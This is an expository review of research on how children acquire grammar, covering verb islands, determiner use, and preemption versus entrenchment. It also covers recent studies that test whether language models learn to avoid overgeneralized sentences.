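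### Does early grammar belong to particular verbs?

If children build grammar in this order, there should be a period when they know how to use individual verbs but have no general transitive construction. Tomasello called these separately learned verb patterns verb islands. His first evidence was a diary of his daughter's speech in her second year, which he published in 1992. She used 162 verbs and similar words, almost half of them in only one type of pattern and more than two thirds in one or two. For example, she used "cut" only with the thing cut, but she used "draw" in several patterns.

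A diary records what a child said, which may be less than she could have said. Experimenters therefore use nonce verbs, invented verbs that no child can have heard before. Akhtar and Tomasello (1997) said "This is called dacking" while one toy did something to another, which gave the children no clue to the order of agent and patient. They then asked the children to make Cookie Monster dack Big Bird. All ten children aged about three years eight months did very well. Only three of the ten children aged about two years nine months did better than chance, although most of the ten managed the same task with familiar verbs.

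*Young German children's early syntactic competence* (Dittmar, Abbot-Smith and colleagues, 2008) reviewed other experiments of this kind. It reported that no study in any language had found children younger than about two and a half using nonce verbs productively when they had to speak or act out a sentence.

Some of these results have other possible explanations. Many English verbs don't take an object, so a child who knows the transitive construction may be right not to use a new verb in it until she has heard someone else do so. That could explain why she doesn't say "He dacked it", but not why she acts out an adult's transitive sentence wrongly. General difficulty with the task isn't enough to explain that error either, because the children in the 1997 experiment could act out familiar verbs.

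Children also seem to build their more complicated sentences around particular words. Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine reported in 2000 that a boy they followed from age two to four regularly said "Why I can...?" and "What she will...?", but correctly formed questions beginning with "How did" and "What do". Even if he had a general rule for where to put the auxiliary, he did not apply it to all his questions.

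Tomasello and Holger Diessel found something similar in sentences that seem to contain one clause inside another. Between the ages of two and five, children said "I think" followed by a simple sentence, but hardly ever "He thinks", "I thought" or "I think that". For many of them, "I think" may have been a fixed phrase meaning "maybe". Children's first relative clauses mostly followed familiar openings, as in "That's the sugar that goes in there". Such sentences give children a starting point, though they are much simpler than "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?", where the relative clause interrupts the question.

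### Tracing utterances back

If children mostly reuse stored phrases, researchers should be able to find the sources of what they say. In 2003 Elena Lieven, Behrens, Jennifer Speares and Tomasello tried this with a two-year-old girl learning English, whom they had recorded for about five hours a week over six weeks. They searched her earlier speech for the closest match to each utterance from the last hour. About two thirds of her multiword utterances were exact repetitions, and about three quarters of the rest differed from something she had said before in only one respect. For example, she said "Where's the butter?" after many other questions that began "Where's the".

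Those proportions are not decisive on their own, because adults repeat themselves too. A researcher who may replace, add or drop a word can also link many sentences to earlier ones, whether or not the speaker used an abstract rule. The figures need to be compared with how well a learner with general categories would account for the same speech.

Colin Bannard, Lieven and Tomasello later made that comparison. As Ibbotson describes it, they built grammars from children's recorded speech, starting with only concrete words and phrases. Adding noun and verb categories worsened the fit for two-year-olds but improved it for three-year-olds. The grammars also differed a lot from child to child at age two, and less at age three. This is better evidence for item-based learning than the percentages of repeated phrases, because it tests grammars with and without categories on the same children's speech.

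### What toddlers look at

Acting out a sentence takes planning, and speaking takes more, but a toddler who can do neither may still look at the picture that matches a sentence. In *Learning Words and Rules*, Gertner, Fisher and Eisengart (2006) therefore measured where children of 21 and 25 months looked. The children watched two screens, one showing a duck doing something to a bunny and the other showing the bunny doing something different to the duck. They heard "The duck is gorping the bunny! Find gorping!" Because "gorping" was a made-up verb, they could identify the matching screen only from the word order. In four experiments, the children looked longer at that screen.

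The researchers concluded that toddlers learn rules as well as words from the start. Fisher, Gertner and colleagues (2010) claim that children store what they hear in abstract terms such as "agent", so they can apply what they learn from one verb to others. The researchers do not think English word order is innate, and the 2010 paper points out that Japanese children have to learn to identify agents by case markers, which are endings or small words that mark a noun's role.

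Dittmar and colleagues, including Tomasello, noticed that the children had heard practice sentences just before the test, such as "The bunny's hugging the duck", which used familiar verbs but the same two animals as the test. A child might have learned from these that the duck is the one acting when "duck" comes first, without knowing anything about agents in general.

They repeated the experiment with forty-eight German 21-month-olds, using a frog and a monkey. During practice, half the children heard ten full transitive sentences. The other half saw the same events but heard only phrases like "This is called washing". In the test, the children who had heard full sentences looked at the matching screen 55% of the time, slightly but reliably more than chance. The others looked at it 51% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. Even the successful group was above chance only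 on the second of the two nonce verbs.

This objection is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less clearly than the two percentages suggest. The researchers compared each group with chance. The groups differed by four percentage points, which, judging from their statistics, is only about one standard error, so the difference could easily be an accident.

German is also a harder test than English. About 21% of the transitive sentences that German children hear have the object before the verb and the subject after it, and in another 11% the case marking is ambiguous. The test sentences gave the children two clues, the usual word order and clear case marking, but neither is fully reliable in everyday speech. The type of video seems to matter too. In the English experiments, 21-month-olds who watched a real boy and girl looked at the matching screen 70% of the time, while 25-month-olds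 who watched people in animal costumes did so only 56% of the time.

French-learning infants seem able to do this even earlier. *Abstract knowledge of word order by 19 months* reports an eye-tracking experiment that used nonce verbs in sentences with word orders French does not allow. The researchers concluded that 19-month-olds have an abstract representation of French word order.

Usage-based researchers have adjusted their account in response. Dittmar and colleagues suggest that a child's knowledge of a construction grows stronger with each example, and that speaking requires strong knowledge, though weak knowledge may be enough to guide where she looks. Practice just before a test could temporarily strengthen weak knowledge. Beekhuizen traces a similar idea to Ronald Langacker, who proposed that a pattern begins to form as soon as two stored expressions overlap, but is at first too weak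 for the child to use in new sentences.

This would explain why the same children seem to know word order in one task and not in another, but it also weakens the account's prediction. If abstract knowledge can exist at 19 months and not appear in speech until age three, a child's failure to use a nonce verb no longer shows that she lacks the general pattern. Researchers would need to measure the strength of abstract knowledge independently of the results they want to explain.

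The looking experiments rule out the strict version of the verb-island account, in which children have no general knowledge of word order until they are about three. The experiments don't establish that the pattern is innate, because 21-month-olds have been listening for almost two years, and both sides agree that children learn the word order of their language in that time.

### The dispute over "a" and "the"

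Researchers have looked for the same kind of evidence in a simpler pattern, the use of "a" and "the". Any English singular noun that can follow "a" can normally follow "the", so a speaker who has a general category of determiners should use many nouns with both. In 1996 Pine and Helen Martindale proposed measuring the overlap. They took the nouns a speaker uses with either word and calculated the share used with both. A child who says "a dog", "the dog", "a sock" and "the plant" has an overlap of one noun in three.

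Overlap in young children's speech is only about 20–40%, but this doesn't show that they have memorized separate phrases. In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, the linguist Charles Yang (2013) points out that overlap is just 25% in the Brown Corpus, a large collection of printed American English, even though professional writers grasp "a" and "the" at least as well as toddlers do.

The explanation lies in how often people use different words. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If the most common noun in a sample occurs 20 times, the second occurs about 10 times, the tenth twice, and the twentieth once. In a sample with twenty such nouns, half have an expected frequency below two, and a noun that occurs once cannot appear with both determiners. Even nouns that occur several times may appear with only one. If a noun occurs n times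 and takes "the" with probability d, the chance of finding it with both is

P(both) = 1 − dⁿ − (1 − d)ⁿ

The two terms after the 1 are the chances that all n uses have "the" and that all n have "a". Most nouns also have a preference. People talk about "the bathroom" more than "a bathroom", but about "a bath" more than "the bath". On average, nouns favor one determiner by a factor of about 2.5. That lowers the chance further:

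| Times the noun occurs | Chance of both, no preference | Chance of both, 2.5 to 1 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 75% | 61% |
| 5 | 94% | 81% |

Yang calculated the overlap that a speaker with a fully general rule would show in each of ten samples, nine from young children and one from the Brown Corpus. The predictions closely matched the observed values, with an agreement of 0.977, where 1 means identical values. He then simulated a learner that could only repeat determiner–noun pairs from 1.1 million utterances of speech to children. Its overlap was lower than every child's. Using the same method, Yang found that a general rule did not fit the signing of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who had been taught about 125 signs and combined them much less freely than the rule predicts.

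*Who's Afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?* (Yang, 2010) had already argued that item-based accounts in general lack adequate statistical support. The objection also applies to verb islands in diaries, since a verb a child says twice can appear in at most two patterns. It doesn't apply to experiments like the one with "dacking", where researchers decide how often each child hears the verb.

### Comparing children with their parents

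Most usage-based researchers, however, credit even very young children with some productivity, as Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) note in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, so a simulated learner that only repeats pairs does not represent their view. A child with two separate frames, "That's a X" and "On the X", would put many of the same nouns in both. She would show some overlap without knowing that "a" and "the" belong to the same category. The better question is whether children show less overlap than adults who use the same words equally often.

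They also explained why comparisons with the Brown Corpus are misleading. Adults know more nouns, so their speech contains more rare ones, which lowers their overlap. In recordings of twelve British families, parents had an average overlap of 68% for nouns their child also used, but 35% for nouns the child did not use.

Pine and colleagues therefore compared each child with a parent on the same nouns and the same number of uses of each. The children, aged two to three, had significantly less overlap than their parents. With the same controls, the children's own overlap also rose with age. This comparison is fairer than Yang's, but it still leaves some doubt, because a child who simply repeats more of the phrases she hears as she gets older may also show more overlap.

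Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech*, tried to separate repetition from productive knowledge. They treated every noun as a weighted coin that comes up "the" or "a". The weight for each noun comes from a distribution around the average for all nouns:

weight of a noun ~ Beta(μ₀ν, (1 − μ₀)ν)

Here μ₀ is the average preference for "the", and ν (nu) controls how similar the nouns are. If ν is low, each noun has its own preference, as it would for a child with separate memorized phrases, while if ν is high, the nouns behave as a class. The model also estimates how much the child learned about each noun from her parents' speech, so the researchers could account for this when testing whether ν rose.

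They applied the model to 27 children, but the recordings of 16 were too sparse to give usable estimates. The best data came from one child whose family had recorded nearly 70% of his waking hours between 9 and 25 months. His productivity started low and rose quickly at around 24 months, and he was the only child with a clear increase by the researchers' strictest standard. Productivity fell for some older children, who may have gone through a phase of combining words too freely, in phrases like "a sky".

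The results favor a usage-based account, but the change happens early and quickly. They also suggest that Pine and Yang could reach opposite conclusions because many of the recordings they relied on began after the most important period and contained too little speech.

### Newer evidence from sixty-four children

In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) used a simpler measure on more children. They had recordings of 64 English-learning children, each talking with a parent for 90 minutes every four months from the age of 14 months. They counted a child as productive once she had used two nouns with both "a" and "the" in a session. On average, children said their first determiner at about 22 months and met this standard at about 30 months. Most had used at least two nouns more than once in an earlier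 session, so they could have met the standard sooner.

It is harder to say how much of the delay is real, because older children talk more, which gives them more chances to use a noun twice. When the researchers randomly cut each child's first productive session down to the number of determiners she had used in an earlier one, she met the standard in only 20% of samples. They compare this with 0% in the earlier sessions, but those sessions score 0% by definition, because they come before the first session that met the standard. What the children knew may have changed, but a good part of the delay may reflect how little they said in the earlier sessions.

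Alhama and colleagues also trained a neural network to fill in missing words in the parents' speech, adding the sessions in order. When they removed "a" and "the" from a child's sentences and had the network restore them, it tended to meet the same standard at the same age as the child (a correlation of 0.71). Part of this agreement is to be expected, since a child who says few nouns gives the network few gaps to fill. The network also produced combinations that were not in its training data. This result is more informative, because it shows that a learner can use "a" and "the" productively without starting out with a category of determiners.

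Other evidence in the same paper complicates this account. German- and French-learning infants of about 14 months can use a determiner to recognize that the new word after it is a noun. So with determiners, as with word order, children understand a pattern many months before they use it freely. Deaf children whose hearing parents have not exposed them to any sign language invent signs, including productive combinations of a determiner and a noun that are absent from their parents' gestures. The children cannot have copied the pattern, so they must be ready in some sense to create it.

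Usage-based researchers have made room for such readiness. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; first published online in June 2025) sets out a constructivist framework with four components for explaining how children develop. Its keywords include "language-ready brain", "multimodal environment", "active learning" and "dynamic development". Earlier descriptions of the usage-based account put less emphasis on the brain being ready for language, though such a brain need not contain universal grammar. The framework is a guide for building theories, and those theories would still have to make the hardest prediction, which is the age at which a particular child, given what she has heard, will first use a new verb in a pattern she has only heard with other verbs.

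## How do learners find out what not to say?

Children sometimes generalize too far. A child who has heard "The ball rolled" and "The man rolled the ball" can infer from "The vase broke" that she can also say "Daddy broke the vase". The same inference leads from "The baby laughed" to "Mom laughed the baby", which adults don't say. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) lists real errors of this kind, including "Don't giggle me" from a three-year-old and "Do you want to see us disappear our heads?" from a six-year-old.

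The linguist C. L. Baker drew attention to this problem in 1979, and it is now called Baker's paradox. Children extend grammatical patterns to verbs they have never heard used that way, and adults rarely correct them, yet all children end up rejecting "Mom laughed the baby". Hearing more speech doesn't obviously help, because a child may not have heard a sentence either because it is wrong or because nobody has needed it yet. Even a child who never makes a mistake has to tell the wrong sentences from the unused ones. When a parent does query an error, the child may miss the point. One child, not quite three, said "Mommy, I poured you". The mother asked "You poured me?", and the child answered "Yeah, with water".

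### Two explanations that overlap

Usage-based researchers have proposed two answers. According to one, called preemption, a child learns that a form is unacceptable because speakers keep using another form with the same function. Whenever someone says "She made the baby laugh" where "She laughed the baby" would have meant the same, the child gains a little evidence against "She laughed the baby". The idea comes from research on single words, where "went" blocks "goed" and "spy" blocks "spyer".

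According to entrenchment, every use of the verb counts as evidence, whatever its function. "The baby laughed" and "Don't laugh at me" are also evidence against "laughed the baby", because a child who has heard "laugh" so often would surely have heard that form by now if English allowed it. The child doesn't have to reason this out. As Ambridge and colleagues point out, a simple neural network can behave the same way, because strengthening the links between "laugh" and the patterns it occurs in weakens its links to other patterns.

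The verb's meaning also matters. Steven Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into narrow classes by meaning and learn which patterns each class allows. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* tests a related idea with speakers of English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and the Mayan language K'iche'. In most of these languages, people were more willing to accept a sentence like "Someone broke the truck" if the cause and its result seemed to form one event. Making a man laugh is easier to think of as two events, amusing him and his laughing. This helps explain which errors sound worst, but the study also found that how often people hear a verb has an effect, and it could not distinguish preemption from entrenchment.

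The reason is that every sentence that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, counted both kinds of evidence for six verbs in about five million utterances from conversations between children and the people looking after them:

| Verb | All uses | Uses like "made her laugh" | Share |
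|---|---|---|---|
| go | 316,515 | 1,295 | 0.4% |
| sleep | 8,614 | 33 | 0.4% |
| cry | 6,166 | 49 | 0.8% |
| laugh | 1,781 | 99 | 5.6% |
| smile | 724 | 15 | 2.1% |
| sneeze | 461 | 31 | 6.7% |

Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the competing pattern. If people reject "laughed the baby" more firmly than "giggled the baby", the reason could be that they have heard "made her laugh" more often than "made her giggle", or just that they have heard "laugh" more often than "giggle". In two earlier studies of adults and children, these two frequencies had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Correlations that high make statistical methods for separating the two causes unreliable.

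### Putting a number on preemption

To compare verbs, researchers need a measure of how strongly one form dominates another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, use this one:

preemption score = (C + 1) / (C + U + 2)

C is the number of times a verb occurs in its conventional pattern, and U the number of times it occurs in the unconventional one. For "donate", the conventional pattern is "She donated the books to the library", and the unconventional one is "She donated the library the books". With some invented counts, the formula gives:

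| Verb | C | U | Preemption score | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| donate | 98 | 0 | 99/100 = 0.99 | 98 |
| give | 48 | 50 | 49/100 = 0.49 | 98 |
| a verb heard once | 1 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1 |
| a verb never heard | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 |

The added 1 and 2 keep the score from reaching certainty after a single example. In this table, "donate" and "give" are equally frequent, so a measure of entrenchment based only on total frequency would be the same for both, although only "donate" resists the second pattern.

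The score leaves out the part of preemption that concerns meaning. It counts uses of "donated the books to the library", but not whether people could have said it the other way in that situation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters for verbs like "telegraph", whose counts may be skewed by the kind of text they appear in.

### The asleep cat

English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat is asleep", but they avoid "the asleep cat". They also avoid putting "afraid", "alive" and "awake" before a noun. Meaning doesn't explain this restriction, since "frightened" means much the same as "afraid" and can come before a noun. Many of the restricted words began as prepositional phrases, but children learn the restriction without knowing that.

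Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, argued that speakers learn to avoid "the asleep cat" by preemption. They hear "the cat that's asleep" in situations where "the asleep cat" would have conveyed the same meaning, and they group "asleep" with similar words. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, give the rates from the 2011 paper's first experiment. Adults put familiar "a-" adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 20% of the time, and comparable adjectives without the "a-" 78% of the time. For invented adjectives, the rates were 62% with the "a-" and 88% without it. The participants had never heard the invented words in a competing pattern, so they must have extended the restriction from words they knew.

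Participants who heard an invented adjective just once or twice in a phrase like "the cat that's asleep" avoided putting it before the noun even more. In a third experiment, Boyd and Goldberg found that participants ignored uninformative examples. A phrase like "the cow that's ablim and proud of itself", where "ablim" is the invented adjective, is uninformative because "proud of itself" can't go before a noun anyway, so the speaker's choice isn't evidence about "ablim". A learner who merely counted patterns would have no reason to treat the two kinds of example differently.

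### Experiments that try to separate the two

The 2015 study by Ambridge and colleagues used verbs instead, and its results favored entrenchment. It tested three groups of 72 participants, aged five to six, nine to ten, and about nineteen. The children helped a toy dog learn English by choosing a happier or sadder face for each of its sentences. No group rated an error as worse because its verb was common in the competing construction. The older children and the adults gave lower ratings to errors with verbs that were common overall, but the youngest children did not.

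Ambridge and colleagues suggest that the competing sentences may be too rare. By their count, sentences like "Daddy made the baby giggle" make up 0.4% of verb uses in speech to children. Still, for each construction, their study included only four verbs that can't be used in it, so they couldn't tell whether preemption worked for some constructions and not others.

*Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization* (Ambridge, Barak and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed earlier data with a better measure, which took account of how strongly a verb is attracted to a pattern. It found that either explanation usually worked on its own, but it could rarely separate the two for sentence patterns. They were easier to separate for words like "unsqueeze", where entrenchment would come from "squeeze" and preemption from "release", so the counts don't overlap. Both had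 an effect, and across all the studies the effect of preemption seemed to grow with age. The failure to find preemption in 2015 is therefore weak evidence against it.

Another approach is to look for cases with no obvious alternative phrasing. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, found that "disappear a rabbit" sounds worse to people than "vanish a rabbit". "Disappear" is the more common verb, and there is a ready alternative, "make a rabbit disappear". English has no standard alternative to "swim children to shore", and people found it just as good as the same phrase with "backstroke", even though "swim" is more common. If frequency mattered by itself, the more common verb should have sounded worse in both cases.

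An invented language gives researchers full control over what people hear. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, describe an early experiment with 80 adults, who learned to talk like a frog called Freddie. Each sentence was a verb followed by "gos" or "kem":

| Verb | With "gos" | With "kem" |
|---|---|---|
| chila (bounce) | 64 times | never |
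| tombat (roll) | never | 64 times |
| coomo (drop) | 32 times | 32 times |

Everyone heard the same sentences, but the meaning of "kem" depended on the condition. In the preemption condition, "gos" and "kem" were near-synonyms, like "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop". In the entrenchment condition, "kem" meant that the ball dropped without anyone acting on it. The participants then rated "chila kem", which they had never heard, against "panjol kem", which had a new verb.

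In the preemption condition, people rated "chila kem" lower than "panjol kem", a result about 139 times as probable if preemption was at work as if it wasn't. In the entrenchment condition, the result was about eleven times as probable if entrenchment had no effect as if it had one. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues, 2025) reports five such experiments with adults and children, some with invented nouns such as "squeako". All five supported preemption, and none showed entrenchment.

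These experiments are the best evidence that learners can use preemption by itself. They are less conclusive about entrenchment, which may take more than an hour or so to build up. "Chila" also always described someone bouncing a ball, so learners in the entrenchment condition had no occasion to expect "chila kem". But entrenchment has this problem in real life too. When speakers have occasion to say "laughed the baby" and say something else, they often use a competing form.

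Preemption can also lower learners' ratings of unconventional sentences in a real language. In *Learning Unacceptability* (Tachihara and Goldberg, 2025), undergraduates in Spanish classes heard conventional Spanish sentences for three days, without any corrections. Afterwards the students, especially those at an intermediate level, rated unconventional sentences lower.

### A rule that counts its exceptions

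Charles Yang thinks children can learn restrictions without negative evidence of any kind. Yang (2015) notes that "away" and "around", like "asleep", sound odd before a noun, as in "the away boss". If children can tell from the sentences they hear that these words belong together and behave like prepositional phrases, they can learn where "asleep" can go without hearing a competing phrase. Goldberg and Boyd replied in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*. One difficulty for Yang's account is "afraid", which also sounds odd before a noun but was never a prepositional phrase.

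Yang's more general proposal is the Tolerance Principle. It says that a rule that applies to N items is productive only if the number of exceptions, e, is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

For N = 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6, so the limit is 21.7. A rule that covers 100 verbs therefore survives at most 21 exceptions.

The formula comes from an argument about processing time. Suppose a speaker keeps exceptions in a list, with the most common ones at the top, and has to check the whole list before applying the rule to a regular word. If there are too many exceptions, it is quicker to drop the rule and list all the words. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, finding a word in a list of 100 takes about 19 steps on average. With a rule and 21 exceptions, the average is about 18 steps, so using the rule is quicker. With 30 exceptions, the average rises to about 23.

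This could explain why children make errors and then stop. Suppose a young child knows ten verbs like "roll" and "break" and has heard six of them with an object. The other four count as exceptions, which is within the limit of 4.3 for ten verbs, so she has a rule and may say "Don't giggle me". Later she knows 100 such verbs and has heard 60 with an object. The proportion is the same, but the 40 exceptions now exceed the limit of 21, so she loses the rule and has to learn the verbs one by one or find narrower rules. She stops making the error even if she has never heard "made me giggle".

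The principle is elegant and makes definite predictions, but these depend a good deal on how the researcher counts. The result can differ according to whether the rule covers all intransitive verbs or only verbs of motion, and whether a verb the child has barely heard counts as an exception. The principle also classes rules as either productive or not, whereas people's ratings of errors vary by degree. There is no direct evidence that speakers search through lists in this way.

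The frog language is a further problem. Only one of its three trained verbs took both particles, so the other two are exceptions, which is within the limit of 2.7 for three items. The rule should therefore hold and "chila kem" should sound fine, but it didn't when the particles were near-synonyms. The count of verbs and particles is also the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why people's judgments differed between them unless the rule itself refers to meaning.

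### Language models avoid many of the same sentences

Language models pose the same puzzle, because a model trained on ordinary text sees very few sentences marked as wrong, yet it can learn to assign a low probability to "donated the library the books". Three studies from 2026 examine whether preemption is the reason.

Guo and colleagues tested 14 models on 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. Their measure was the difference in average surprisal per word:

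difference = surprisal of the unconventional sentence − surprisal of the conventional sentence

For Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the difference was 3.12 bits for "donate" and 0.21 for "give". Across 80 verbs, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human choices between sentences like "gave the teacher the flowers" and "gave the flowers to the teacher". In the Pythia family of models, the correlation rose from 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.78 for the largest. There were also some odd failures, such as "cable" (to send a telegram), where people accept both patterns but the model strongly favored one.

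To separate preemption from entrenchment, they compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 equally common verbs that don't. (They based this comparison on Robenalt and Goldberg's study, but in their reference list they credit it to Winkler and colleagues, whose paper is about something else.) The difference in surprisal was 2.36 bits for verbs with a dominant competitor and 0.91 bits for the others. In a statistical analysis, the preemption score also predicted the model's behavior much better than total frequency did.

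But this comparison is not a fair test of entrenchment, which concerns patterns in which a verb does not occur. "Give" is very common, but people use it in both patterns, so no theory predicts that its frequency should block either one. And a verb with a dominant pattern by definition mostly occurs in that pattern, so any model that had learned this would assign the other pattern a lower probability. The result shows that models learn which patterns individual verbs usually occur in, whatever the mechanism.

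Another doubt is that the "preemption" scores for verbs like "laugh" seem to come largely from sentences like "The boy laughed", which are evidence for entrenchment. This is because Guo and colleagues sort the verbs' uses mainly into transitive and intransitive, and put "made the window break" in a separate category. They report that including the separate category hardly changed the scores.

### Changing what a model reads

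Researchers can change the evidence a model learns from, which they can't do with children. Guo and colleagues took a small version of GPT-2 that was already trained and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little more, on extra sentences with ten verbs. Tripling the conventional sentences increased the difference in surprisal by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unconventional ones reduced it by only 0.29 bits. They argue that preemption predicts this asymmetry, because the established form makes the other one less likely. But they concede that the model's original training text favored the conventional forms, which could produce the same result.

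Wang and colleagues make a more basic objection. A difference between two sentences can grow because the error becomes less likely or because the conventional sentence becomes more likely. Here is a made-up example, in bits per word:

| | Before | After more sentences like "made Mary laugh" |
|---|---|---|
| Tommy laughed Mary | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Tommy made Mary laugh | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.5 |

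The difference has grown, which looks like preemption, but the model now assigns the error a higher probability than before. Wang and colleagues therefore look only at the error's surprisal.

They also used filtered training, removing chosen sentences from the training text, as other researchers have done to study rare constructions. They trained their models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation with children, so they could control the evidence from the start. They made two versions of the text for each of the six verbs in the table above. For "laugh", they removed all 99 sentences like "made her laugh" from one version and 99 other sentences with "laugh" from the other, so the verb was equally common in both. If sentences like "made her laugh" teach a model to avoid "Tommy laughed Mary" more than other sentences with "laugh" do, the model trained without them should find "Tommy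 laughed Mary" less surprising than the other model does.

For most of the verbs, however, models that had not seen "made her laugh" assigned higher surprisal to the error than models that had. The likely reason is that verbs like "melt" occur in both "melted the butter" and "made the butter melt". If a model learns that these patterns go together, training on "made her laugh" can make "laughed her" more probable. Surprisal at the two patterns also tended to move in the same direction during training, after a batch that contained a sentence like "made her laugh", whereas preemption predicts that the two should move apart.

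The researchers then removed such sentences for every verb, 7,452 in all. This time the errors became less surprising than in the comparison models, though the effect was weak. When they removed the sentences only for intransitive verbs and kept those with verbs like "melt", the effect mostly remained, except for "laugh". So the models may learn something like preemption from many verbs together, though they don't learn it from one verb at a time.

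The study has limits. The two versions differ by only 15 sentences for "smile". To help the models, the researchers reduced each word to its base form, so that "laughed" became "laugh", and the results for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed when they skipped this step. They also counted sentences with "let" as competitors, although letting a baby sleep is different from making it sleep. The safest conclusion is that models of this size, trained on this text, showed no consistent preemption for single verbs.

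### Invented words

The third study tested whether models extend a restriction to words they have never seen, as Boyd and Goldberg's participants did. Bonial and colleagues gave seven models pairs of sentences such as "The asleep cat purred" and "The cat that was asleep purred". Most of the models had to choose between the two, and for the others the researchers compared surprisal. These are the rates at which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the people in Boyd and Goldberg's experiment put each type of adjective before the noun:

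| | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, like "asleep" | 22.5% | 20% |
| Familiar, like "sleeping" | 95% | 78% |
| Invented, like "asneld" | 75% | 62% |
| Invented, like "blelming" | 65% | 88% |

The model's choices looked much like people's with familiar words, but the restriction disappeared with invented ones. None of the other models did much better. The largest gap in the right direction was 7.5 percentage points, against 26 for people. Yet when Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to sort 40 invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones, it got 39 right. A model can evidently recognize a category without applying it, which matters for how researchers test models.

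The comparison with people is rough, though, because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own phrases, using different invented words. "Blelming" may also be a poor control, because it looks like an ordinary verb in "the cat that was blelming", which could lead a model to favor that phrase over "the blelming cat".

The results for verbs were less clear. Bonial and colleagues invented verbs and used a few sentences of context to show that each meant either a transfer, like "sell", or a way of moving something, like "drag". English allows "sold her the document" but not "dragged her the document". GPT-4o-mini chose the pattern "verbed her sister the document" for 35% of the transfer verbs and 12.5% of the motion verbs. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and the other models showed little or none. Bonial and colleagues don't count this as true preemption, because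 the restriction may follow from what the verbs mean.

They contrast these failures with coercion, in which hearers reinterpret a word to fit its context. "She drank the bottle" makes sense because "bottle" can stand for its contents. In one test, a few sentences established that a "glempkit" was a container and a "tropmir" a substance. The models then had to choose between "he sipped the glempkit" and "he chipped the tropmir". Two human judges preferred the first kind of sentence, in which a container stands for its contents, 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%, but four of the seven models were between 49% and 60%, not far from chance.

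So the claim in the paper's subtitle that "Models Coerce" is too strong, at least for invented words. The two options also differ in their verbs and context, and either difference could affect the choice. Bonial and colleagues' explanation is still reasonable. In "sipped the glempkit", the verb shows that the object must be something to drink, whereas no word in "the cat that was asleep" shows that the speaker avoided "the asleep cat".

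### Why the three studies disagree

| | Guo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Bonial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large models as released, plus fine-tuning of GPT-2 | Small models trained from scratch on filtered text | Models as released |
| Words tested | Familiar verbs | Six familiar verbs | Familiar and invented adjectives and verbs |
| Measure | Surprisal of the error minus that of the conventional form | Surprisal of the error alone | Choice between two sentences, or the one with lower surprisal |
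| Conclusion | Preemption | None for single verbs, a weak effect across verbs | Familiar restrictions, but no preemption for invented words |

In all three studies, models favor the conventional sentence for most familiar words. The studies' explanations differ, largely because their measures do. Guo and colleagues measure the difference in likelihood between the conventional sentence and the error, so the effect of extra conventional sentences can look like preemption even if the error becomes no less likely. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with their own models. When they switched to this measure, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, which they had not done before.

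Fine-tuning changes preferences that a model already has, so it can't show how the model acquired them. Training on filtered text can, but Wang and colleagues' models were trained on far less text than the ones Guo and colleagues tested, and the effect might appear with more.

A model could learn from examples of "asleep" that the word doesn't go before a noun and still not know whether an invented word like "asneld" can. So Bonial and colleagues' results are compatible with preemption for individual familiar words, but they give no evidence that the models learned those words that way. The weak effect across verbs in Wang and colleagues' models doesn't conflict with the failure on new adjectives either, since the models had seen those verbs in many other sentences.

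Of the three, the filtered training most directly tests preemption as a way of learning. It counts against the idea that text alone is enough for preemption, at least for single verbs and at the scale of a child's input. People in the frog experiments saw animations of what each sentence described, so they could tell when two forms meant the same thing. A model trained only on text has to infer this from the surrounding words. Some transcripts of children's conversations include notes on what was happening, but Wang and colleagues left these notes out of their training text. If models trained with the notes treated "made her laugh" as evidence against "laughed her", that would suggest the earlier models failed to do so because they lacked information about the situation.

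## How can a learner without innate grammar find constructions in text?

A learner has to find the pattern that "Tommy laughed Mary" misuses before it can work out that the sentence is wrong. A child can use the situation, such as the cup of milk that comes with "Want milk?", but a program that learns from text has only the words and their order. Programs that track which words occur near each other still find many constructions. How impressive that is depends on what their designers give them to start with.

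Infants track similar statistics. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds could use transitional probability, the probability that one syllable follows another:

P(Y | X) = occurrences of XY / occurrences of X

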